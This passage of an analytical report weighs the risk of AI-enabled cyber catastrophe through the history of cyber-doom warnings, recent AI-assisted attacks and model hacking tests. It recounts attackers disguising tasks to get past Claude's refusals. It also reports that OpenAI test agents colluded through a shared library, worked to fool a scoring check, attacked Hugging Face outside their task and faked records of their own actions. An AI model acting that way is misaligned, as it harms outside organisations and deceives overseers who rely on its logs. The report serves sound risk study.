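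In June 1997, the National Security Agency went further than RAND and attacked real networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. Its team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban hackers, using ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command. One of the team's leaders said they had used only about 30 percent of what they had available.

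The exercise also included attacks on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes that part as a tabletop game, although Martelle says the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. Either way, Eligible Receiver was strong evidence that outsiders could get into military networks, but much weaker evidence that they could black out a city.

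Real intruders soon broke into Defense Department systems in an incident called Solar Sunrise. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the incident had confirmed the exercise's findings, including that the department had no effective way to warn of an attack. In December 1998, the department created its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

In February 2010, CNN broadcast a simulation in which ten former officials played the president's advisers during a cyberattack. The organizers' account, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cyber ShockWave*, lists the security firm Symantec and the defense contractor General Dynamics among the simulation's supporters. In the scenario, malicious software hidden in a basketball app cuts off more than 20 million phones. An attack on an electricity trading platform then helps black out much of the East Coast.

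According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the scenario also included a heat wave, a hurricane that had disrupted fuel supplies, and explosions at electric substations in two states. These additions gave the attackers a good deal of help. Some participants later briefed an audience on Capitol Hill, according to the center's *Cyber ShockWave panelists offer eye-opening analysis*.

The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" is older than these exercises. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, and Michael Middleton traced it from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*. They found that government officials did most to promote the idea and that journalists repeated their claims uncritically, often without evidence about who would attack.

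Its best-known user was Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), he described several simultaneous attacks on infrastructure, combined with a physical attack, that would kill people and "paralyze and shock the nation". He could point to a virus that had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and to intruders who had gained access to some American control systems. But he gave no example of an attack that had derailed a train or contaminated a city's water, both of which he said could happen.

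Panetta then asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which the Senate blocked a month later. Nothing that fits his description has happened in the fourteen years since.

### Lawson's case against cyber doom

Lawson has been making the skeptical case since at least 2011. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), he accepts for the sake of argument that hackers could knock out infrastructure on a huge scale, but disputes the claim that panic and then economic or social collapse would follow.

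Lawson compares these predictions to those of military theorists in the 1920s, who thought modern societies were so interdependent that bombing would paralyze them. The Second World War proved them wrong. Even in Hiroshima, survivors restored electricity to some areas within a day. He also cites the blackout of August 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power for up to two days. A sociologist in New York saw no panic or jump in crime, and found residents directing traffic.

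This is good evidence against panic and collapse, but it says little about damage. Lawson himself cites estimates that the 2003 blackout cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. An attack with the same effect would pass a $1 billion threshold for economic damage however calmly New Yorkers behaved. The wartime evidence has the same limit, because the bombers failed to break morale but did destroy the cities. (Accounts even differ on whether the blackout killed anyone. Lewis writes that nobody died, while Lawson mentions a report of as many as eleven deaths.)

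Lawson returned to the subject in October 2026. Curi (2026) had reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe. The executives thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

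Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, says this repeats the old script, in which catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear of it prompts action sooner. He argues that journalists help by treating the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

Cyber ShockWave shows what he means. Its organizers wrote that participants "concluded" that American networks and infrastructure are vulnerable to cyberattack, but the scenario's writers had assumed that vulnerability from the start. Participants could learn something about the government's legal powers and who would be in charge, which seems useful, but they couldn't learn how likely the attack was. Lawson accepts that this kind of planning has value but objects when people treat it as a forecast.

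He also objects to treating serious people's worry as a reason to worry. That goes too far if he means that expert opinion counts for nothing, but how much it counts depends on how often experts raise false alarms. Suppose officials would issue a warning in 90 percent of cases where the danger is serious and in 80 percent of cases where it isn't. Their warning would then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.125. AI executives may deserve more weight on what their unreleased models can do, because they have seen it firsthand. They have no such inside knowledge of whether a foreign government wants to attack or how fast a power company would recover.

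Lawson also charges that people who spread fear benefit from it. He compares "day after" exercises to marketing aimed at Congress. Lewis tells a supporting story about a man who wrote an early report warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor. When asked why he had warned of an attack that clearly wasn't coming, the man said he had hoped to scare people into action. He is anonymous, so nobody can check the story. Panetta's warning fits the pattern too, since he asked for a bill in the same speech. So does Curi's report that the AI companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster.

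A motive makes someone's word weaker evidence, because they might have said the same thing anyway, but it doesn't make the claim false. Panetta would have wanted his bill whether or not the danger was real. A motive matters much less when the evidence doesn't depend on the person's word. Someone who thought the National Security Agency was seeking a bigger budget in 1997 would still have had to explain how its team got into the Pentagon's networks.

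AI companies also have conflicting interests. A company might exaggerate the danger to influence legislation, or play it down to protect sales. Curi writes that a first serious disaster would turn an already wary public further against AI and its leaders.

Lawson also overstates what Curi reported. He writes as though the companies together expect a catastrophe within six to 12 months, whereas she attributes that forecast to "many AI industry insiders". She also reports that many top researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable. They could hold that view even if OpenAI's exercises don't assume it. The insiders' forecast runs until about October 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. Without a definition of a "major event", people may disagree about whether it has come true.

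Some critics make a separate argument that false alarms distract from real threats. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton say that 25 years of worry about power grids left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) makes a similar complaint about British ministers' language. The argument seems plausible, but Lawson and Middleton rely on other experts' opinions and don't show that a government less worried about the grid would have spotted the Russian operation sooner.

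### What 2026 did to the skeptical case

In 2025, skeptics had good reasons to doubt that AI had changed much. John Halstead, who later co-wrote the GovAI study of worms, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that his team leaned toward "the more cyber-chill takes". One reason was that the damage from past attacks, which he used as a base rate, didn't seem very large to him. He also thought that a catastrophic attack set "a very high capability bar", because an AI would have to carry out many different tasks on its own in unfamiliar systems. He said that breaking into the most secure systems would take something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

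Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, wasn't worried either. He said the results "aren't great" when researchers tell an AI to break into a network by itself. He expected defenders to gain the most over ten years, because AI could find flaws in a product before its release, letting its maker fix them before attackers could use them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disproved the claim that AI can't break into a network on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) describes a sophisticated attack in several steps. Sources told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI's later tests of Astra also suggest that AI can break into networks on its own.

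Schneier had predicted that AI would improve at attacking ("It'll get better"), and he called the period before defenders catch up "kind of scary". His long-run argument is unaffected, but it depends on owners installing fixes, which many do slowly.

AI now meets part of the capability threshold in Halstead's argument, but a break-in at a technology company doesn't show that AI could get through a power grid's defenses. The base rate he cited is still correct, but it describes a time when few people could build a destructive worm. His 2026 study with Righetti considers the damage to expect if many more people could build one. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because he still doesn't think AI has given ordinary hackers that ability.

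### Does the old record apply to a new tool?

People who warn about AI can reply that the earlier predictions failed because attackers had worse tools, but the strength of this reply depends on the attacker. According to Lewis, criminals and most states lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe, while Russia and China had the skill but feared retaliation. AI could supply the missing skill, but it wouldn't obviously reduce the fear of retaliation. The decades without a catastrophe are therefore still good evidence against warnings about a deliberate Chinese attack, but much weaker evidence against warnings about a criminal gang with a capable model.

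But earlier generations also said their technology was new. In the Cyber ShockWave report, a former acting head of the CIA compared 2010 to 1945, when people first encountered nuclear weapons. The bombing theorists made a similar excuse when New York got through several blackouts in the 1930s without serious disorder. They argued that a deliberate attack would be different, but the war proved them wrong.

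The argument that AI makes the threat new is a good reply to doubters only when someone can identify a difference that matters and measure it. RAND's designers could only assume that entry would be cheap for attackers. Researchers can now test how much of an intrusion a model completes, and how that changes from one model to the next. Today's warnings can therefore draw on better evidence than those of the 1990s, but only about capability.

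Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Transformer that society has never used anything like today's language models, so "there isn't a database for it", and people may feel safer than they are. She is right that a short record can't prove safety, but it also makes every estimate less certain, including the forecast by insiders who expect a major event by October 2027. Some past cases are still relevant, because AI doesn't change everything that affects the outcome. Companies have restored their systems after many attacks, and governments have decided many times whether to risk retaliation.

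Véliz also says that society can't wait for things to go wrong before correcting them, because they could go very wrong. This is a reason to take precautions even against an unlikely disaster, but it isn't evidence that a disaster is likely.

### Prevented or imaginary?

A warning can also defeat itself. If people listen and protect themselves, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks foolish.

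Skeptics usually cite the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, utilities and governments, and organizations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Only minor failures occurred on January 1, 2000.

People still disagree about why the night was quiet. Some credit the repairs, but others point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and fared about as well. Defenders of the repairs answer that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that everyone benefited from the fixes software makers built into their products. Both sides can explain the quiet night, so it can't settle the argument.

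Engineers could test a warning about the Year 2000 bug by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program. If the program failed, the danger to it was real, though the test couldn't show how far the trouble would have spread. The equivalent for cyberattacks is to attack a copy of a system without its new defenses. The Eligible Receiver exercise came close to this for military networks, because its team attacked them before the Defense Department had reorganized to defend them.

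Damage to those who ignored a warning is also evidence that the danger was real. WannaCry hit computers whose owners hadn't installed Microsoft's patch, which is a good sign that the patch protected many others. Suppose the chance of serious damage among unprotected organizations is 80 percent if the wider danger was real and 10 percent if it was imaginary. Seeing that damage would then multiply the odds of a real danger by eight, and seeing none would divide them by 4.5. The comparison is less reliable for attacks than for a date bug, because attackers choose their targets and may not bother with a small, poorly defended company.

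Defenses can explain the absence of a catastrophe only after they are put in place. Panetta said the country would remain vulnerable without legislation, and the Senate blocked the bill he wanted. This counts against the idea that his warning prevented the disaster, but doesn't rule it out, because President Obama ordered voluntary security standards for critical infrastructure in 2013 and Congress passed a law on sharing threat information in 2015.

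Prevented attacks can also leave traces that an imaginary danger wouldn't, such as a foiled intrusion or malicious code found in a control system before anyone uses it. Deterrence is harder to detect, because a government that decides not to attack may leave no public evidence that it considered attacking.

The same dispute could soon arise over AI. In August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that within months AI could help attackers mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on hospitals and water treatment plants, and called for a global effort to strengthen defenses (Fox Business, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). If attacks don't surge in 2027, the companies could credit that effort, and Lawson could add the letter to his list of failed predictions. The companies could make the question easier to settle by saying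 now how many successful attacks they expect on hospitals that improve their defenses and on hospitals that don't.

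## What have attackers and AI agents done with AI so far?

Spies and criminals have used AI to break into companies and government agencies since at least 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents hacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are the most direct evidence of how much AI helps attackers and what they choose to do with it. Most public information about them comes from AI companies, security firms and governments, which publish only part of what they have.

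### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts over the next ten days and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

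The attackers chose the targets and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as moving from mapping a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

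Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure describes how the attackers divided the labor rather than uplift. Password-guessing programs, which hackers have used for decades, also do nearly all of the guessing. Measuring uplift would require knowing how many of the 30 organizations the same group could have broken into without Claude. A well-funded state group might have broken into a handful anyway.

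The group mostly used common open-source hacking tools. Anthropic infers that less skilled groups could soon copy the method, which is plausible. But a competent team could also have run those tools by hand, though more slowly. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that other investigators could look for. The best evidence that AI's share was 80 to 90 percent is the record of requests to Claude, which only Anthropic holds, so outsiders have to trust its estimate. The company also used the report to recommend AI, which it sells, for cyber defense. None of this suggests that the campaign didn't happen.

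CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* treats the Chinese campaign as significant but unusual, and presents a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as more typical. A single capable hacker directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and refine exploits. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the hacker had gotten around the refusal and started the attack. This is better evidence of uplift than the Chinese campaign, because one person scouting hundreds of servers seems harder to explain without AI than a state team reaching 30 targets. But it still depends on an untested judgment about what the hacker could have done without AI.

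### Spying and data theft in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was finding similar methods among many kinds of attackers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

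The Russian group's AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time building new ones. If AI lets attackers rebuild their tools quickly and for little money, this defense loses much of its value. Anthropic says that attackers can now outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory". That qualification is sensible, because the speed of the rebuilding doesn't show how long the new versions went unnoticed.

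Microsoft had already published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices. The report gives this case some outside support and makes it more credible than the 2025 operation, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic also found criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, a thief broke into a software vendor and took data from thousands of organizations that used its product.

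Anthropic concludes from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The ShinyHunters cases support this only weakly, because the group was already known for large thefts. Cases involving newcomers would be stronger evidence. Anthropic mentions an activist who ran a campaign with stolen access to AI models, and CyberScoop notes that the same report covers Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. But a student can be an excellent hacker, so even these cases need evidence of what the people could do before they had AI.

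### Water systems and a British power plant

Attacks on water and electricity are closer than data theft to the catastrophes people warn about. In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in several American states, and US agencies reported that someone was using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. The published evidence doesn't show that AI played any part in the water attacks, although news coverage soon connected them to the scripts.

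A disruption that began in late July affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). On July 30, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. The agencies' *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed the controllers' addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. Some systems lost pressure and some flooded. The agencies had seen this behavior only with controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and their notice doesn't mention AI.

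The warning about AI came on August 19 and concerned controllers made by a different company, Siemens. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Water was one of the six sectors most affected, but the agencies don't connect the scripts to the July attacks or explain how they knew AI had written them.

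Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the script targeted a kind of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of industrial controllers in general, but the script and the water attacks involved different makes. The same people could be behind both campaigns, but TechInformed points out that Siemens didn't attribute the activity in its warning to Iran or anyone else. Iran is the main suspect in the Minnesota attacks, but intelligence agencies hadn't reached a definite conclusion when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on them in early August.

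The water attacks also didn't obviously need AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often targeted controllers that utilities had connected directly to the internet through a cellular modem, often with weak or default passwords. Hackers had earlier used much the same approach at a water plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The FBI and EPA suggest that one method might work at many utilities because outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways.

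Some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution, but the agency said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The harm was physical but far below any of the thresholds for a catastrophe.

In the same month, hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The Telegraph broke the story in August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government said the plant was a small generator and that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek noted that other newspapers had largely relied on the Telegraph's account and that British officials had released almost no information. Sabin's article gives no evidence that AI helped with this attack, although its headline is about AI "supercharging" attacks on utilities. A security executive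 told her he had "medium confidence" that the British and American attacks came from the same group. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that the group used AI in either country.

In a better-documented case, an attacker used AI to try to access water controls and failed. The security firm Dragos studied the intrusion, at a water utility, in which the attacker relied on Claude. According to Fixed Intel, the model researched the equipment, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. None of the guesses worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Claude had still identified an industrial system as a target and learned about it quickly, which could help attackers who know little about such equipment.

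### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software library, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

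These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents posted.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were supposed to use didn't give a way in. Within hours, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answers without hacking the target. But in their written reasoning, they assumed the scoring system would check how they had gotten the flag and reject it. They spent much of their later work trying to fool this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have passed with the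 flags they already had.

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. Early the next day, one of them made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on the company's servers. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack, although their reasoning showed they recognized it was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

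No person chose the target of this break-in or approved any step, so it is much stronger evidence of autonomy than the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, in which people did both. The break-in makes CSIS's judgment that autonomous attacks are "largely aspirational" look out of date. It also comes closer than the espionage campaign to meeting California's condition that a model act without meaningful human oversight.

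The break-in is weaker evidence of what criminals could do. OpenAI supplied the computing power, started the agents on a hacking task, and used an internal model that outsiders couldn't access. The agents were also lucky that the credentials were exposed. Success against a single company is also weak evidence of what agents could do to the internet as a whole. But these agents were looking for information, and a similar group told to destroy data might have done much more harm.

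METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators agreed not to assess how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, so their work can't be used to estimate the damage. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

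In about 7 percent of the records, agents had faked some of their own actions, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more elaborate ones. This incident shows that an AI agent can tamper with a company's logs, which are usually the best evidence of what the agent did.

### Did the attack need AI?

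In an attack reported in October 2026, hackers got into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French grocery stores and raised temperatures as high as 122 degrees Fahrenheit (50 degrees Celsius). Food spoiled and some equipment caught fire. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. That is the largest published loss from any attack described here, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

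Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, thought that the attackers had probably used AI to some degree, because so many programmers do. He may well be right, but if AI use is that common, it matters little that these attackers used it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 attackers use AI to write code, and that 10 of those 80 would have failed without it. Investigators who found signs of AI in all 80 attacks would be correct that it was used, but it would have made the difference in only 10 of them.

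Signs that attackers used AI are hard to find. AI-written code sometimes contains recognizable mistakes. CSIS mentions two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws typical of templates from WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Better code may not contain such mistakes. Attackers can also use AI to remove the habits of language and style that investigators use to identify a group, which may hide both their use of AI and their identity.

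Traces of AI can show that attackers used it, but not how much it helped them. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. It can observe the attack with AI, but it has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. For evidence of uplift, investigators could compare how many victims a group reached, and how quickly, before and after it started using AI. They could also look for failed attempts before the attackers had AI, or show that the attackers lacked a skill the attack required.

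The same problem affects counts of "AI-enabled" attacks. The security firm CrowdStrike reported an 89 percent rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025, but CSIS says this figure needs context because most of the attacks used existing methods. The count can also rise without any increase in total attacks. For example, if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks each year and the share by groups that use AI goes from 20 to 38 percent, "AI-enabled" attacks rise by 90 percent.

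### What a count of vulnerabilities can show

Counts of vulnerabilities can mislead too. Suppose software makers and researchers start using AI and find 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year, twice as many as the year before. If attackers exploit 1 percent of each year's vulnerabilities, the number exploited also doubles, from 500 to 1,000.

The steady percentage sounds reassuring, but it applies to a total that has doubled. The table uses these invented numbers to show the difference.

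| | Vulnerabilities recorded | Share exploited | Number exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| After it, with the same share | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| After it, with no extra exploitation | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed flat while the total number of flaws doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled.

But twice as many exploited flaws doesn't mean twice as much damage. Such a list would count the Windows flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya once, the same as a flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses. The totals also wouldn't show who benefited from AI. A vulnerability that a software maker finds with AI and fixes the same week adds to the count, although it makes users safer. And attackers may exploit many of the others without using AI. A rising total could mean that AI has sped up the discovery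 of flaws without making attackers more dangerous.

### Who holds the evidence?

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which makes them the best source on how attackers use AI. But each company can see only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledged about Claude in 2025, and no provider can monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. A company may also be unable to follow an attack once the attacker leaves the chat, so it can know that its model wrote an exploit without knowing what the victim lost.

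The way companies find cases also affects the totals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems or its investigators identified them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software. That figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. People who write malware may be easier to catch than people who ask innocent-looking questions about networks, and the most careful attackers may be missing. Some attackers also use other people's accounts. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, a criminal ran attacks for about three weeks with access he had stolen from a victim.

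Published case studies are even less representative, since Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. The conflicting interests behind companies' warnings also affect which cases they publish, because a dramatic case can make a company look vigilant, but it can also make its safeguards look poor.

Security firms investigate from the victims' side, so they can examine the damage and the tools attackers leave behind, but they usually can't see the attackers' conversations with a model. They know most about customers who can afford them, which probably leaves out many small water utilities. They also sell protection against the threats they describe, but their reports can still be reliable. Dragos, for example, could have described the water utility case as a near disaster, but it said that the attacker never got into the control systems.

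Governments may know the most about attacks on infrastructure, because they receive reports from victims and can add secret intelligence, but they release the least detail. The Siemens warning was meant to get owners to secure their equipment, which didn't require explaining how the agencies had recognized AI-written code, but readers need that explanation to judge how much AI matters. Governments may also play down an attack to avoid alarming the public, and rules on reporting incidents affect how much they hear.

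Independent investigators could correct some of these biases, but they need companies' permission to investigate. The only outside account of the most autonomous attack so far, by METR, depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions.

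### Why has the damage been small?

None of the published losses in these cases comes close to California's $1 billion threshold. Even if Intermarché lost €90 million, that would be about a tenth of the threshold, and AI's role in that case is unknown. The cases show that attackers use AI in serious operations, and that it probably lets small groups work faster and attack more targets, though nobody has measured by how much. None of them is a confirmed example of AI making a very destructive attack possible.

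One explanation for the limited damage is that the models available to attackers weren't good enough. Claude invented findings in 2025 and failed to get into the water utility's controls. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and the cases it reported in 2026 involved weaker ones. If limited ability has kept the damage down, the damage should grow as attackers get better models, and estimates of the danger based on past incidents will be too low.

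Another explanation is that most of these attackers didn't want to destroy anything. Spies try to stay hidden, and extortionists want a victim who can still pay. One ShinyHunters intruder went from a single stolen token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The intruder could probably have deleted a lot of data. If this explanation is right, the small amount of damage so far is weak evidence of what attackers could do, and the risk depends more on whether people who want destruction, such as those who attacked the water systems, start using the same methods.

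The thefts through software vendors matter most for judging how many organizations an attacker using AI can reach. In 2026, a criminal with Claude's help got into one vendor and, through it, reached thousands of its customers. NotPetya also reached its first victims through one supplier's software. The criminal in 2026 copied data but didn't wipe it, and access to customers' records doesn't always include the power to delete them or to run programs on the customers' machines.

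## What do tests of AI models show about real attacks?

Past incidents can't show why AI has done so little damage, but tests can help because researchers choose the goal, turn off the model's safeguards and watch how far it gets. In April 2026, the best model finished an attack on a small, weakly defended practice network in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had broken into a much better secured network in every run they completed. These results are strong evidence of the models' ability to attack networks, but most tests leave out the security staff who would try to stop a real attack.

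### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a hacking puzzle, often called a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a single system and retrieve hidden text as proof. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its puzzles into four levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the hardest require ten or more years of experience. No model could solve one of these expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports, Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, solved them 73 percent of the time.

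AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Soon afterwards, the puzzles became too easy to measure progress. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six puzzles rated above eight hours on every attempt.

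Other tests use real software. Some, including ExploitBench, give the model a known flaw. Others require the model to find a flaw itself, which is closer to what the maker of a new worm would need to do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes one such test, FrontierCyber, which the firm ran on current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. One of the flaws Astra found was a zero-day in a widely used database. Anyone who could reach the database server over a network could have used this flaw to run commands on the server.

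Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, Elite. With so few challenges, a model able to solve 35 percent of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5 percent of the time. The tiers are also only predictions of difficulty, and not very good ones, since Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (39 percent) than of the Medium ones (30 percent).

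Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own testers got Astra to break out of a hardened browser. Socket warns against confusing the two evaluations. OpenAI's result shows Astra can successfully attack at least one well-protected target, while Irregular's suggests it can't do so routinely.

A cyber range is a simulated company network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range with an industrial control system, in three of ten.

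AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

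The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. More runs on the same network would provide little evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

None of these tests measures uplift. Controlled studies of how much a model helps hackers are rare, but *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of tests from Meta, includes one of the few published. In that study, 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in attacking systems, tried one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a different one with Meta's Llama 3 as well. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. The design was weak, because people may improve with practice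 and the two challenges may not have been equally hard. The result is also too old to be much evidence about uplift from Mythos or Astra.

### Was Claude Mythos only incremental progress?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Many earlier tests gave the model a known flaw to exploit. If Anthropic was right, one model could both find and exploit flaws in some of the most carefully checked software in the world.

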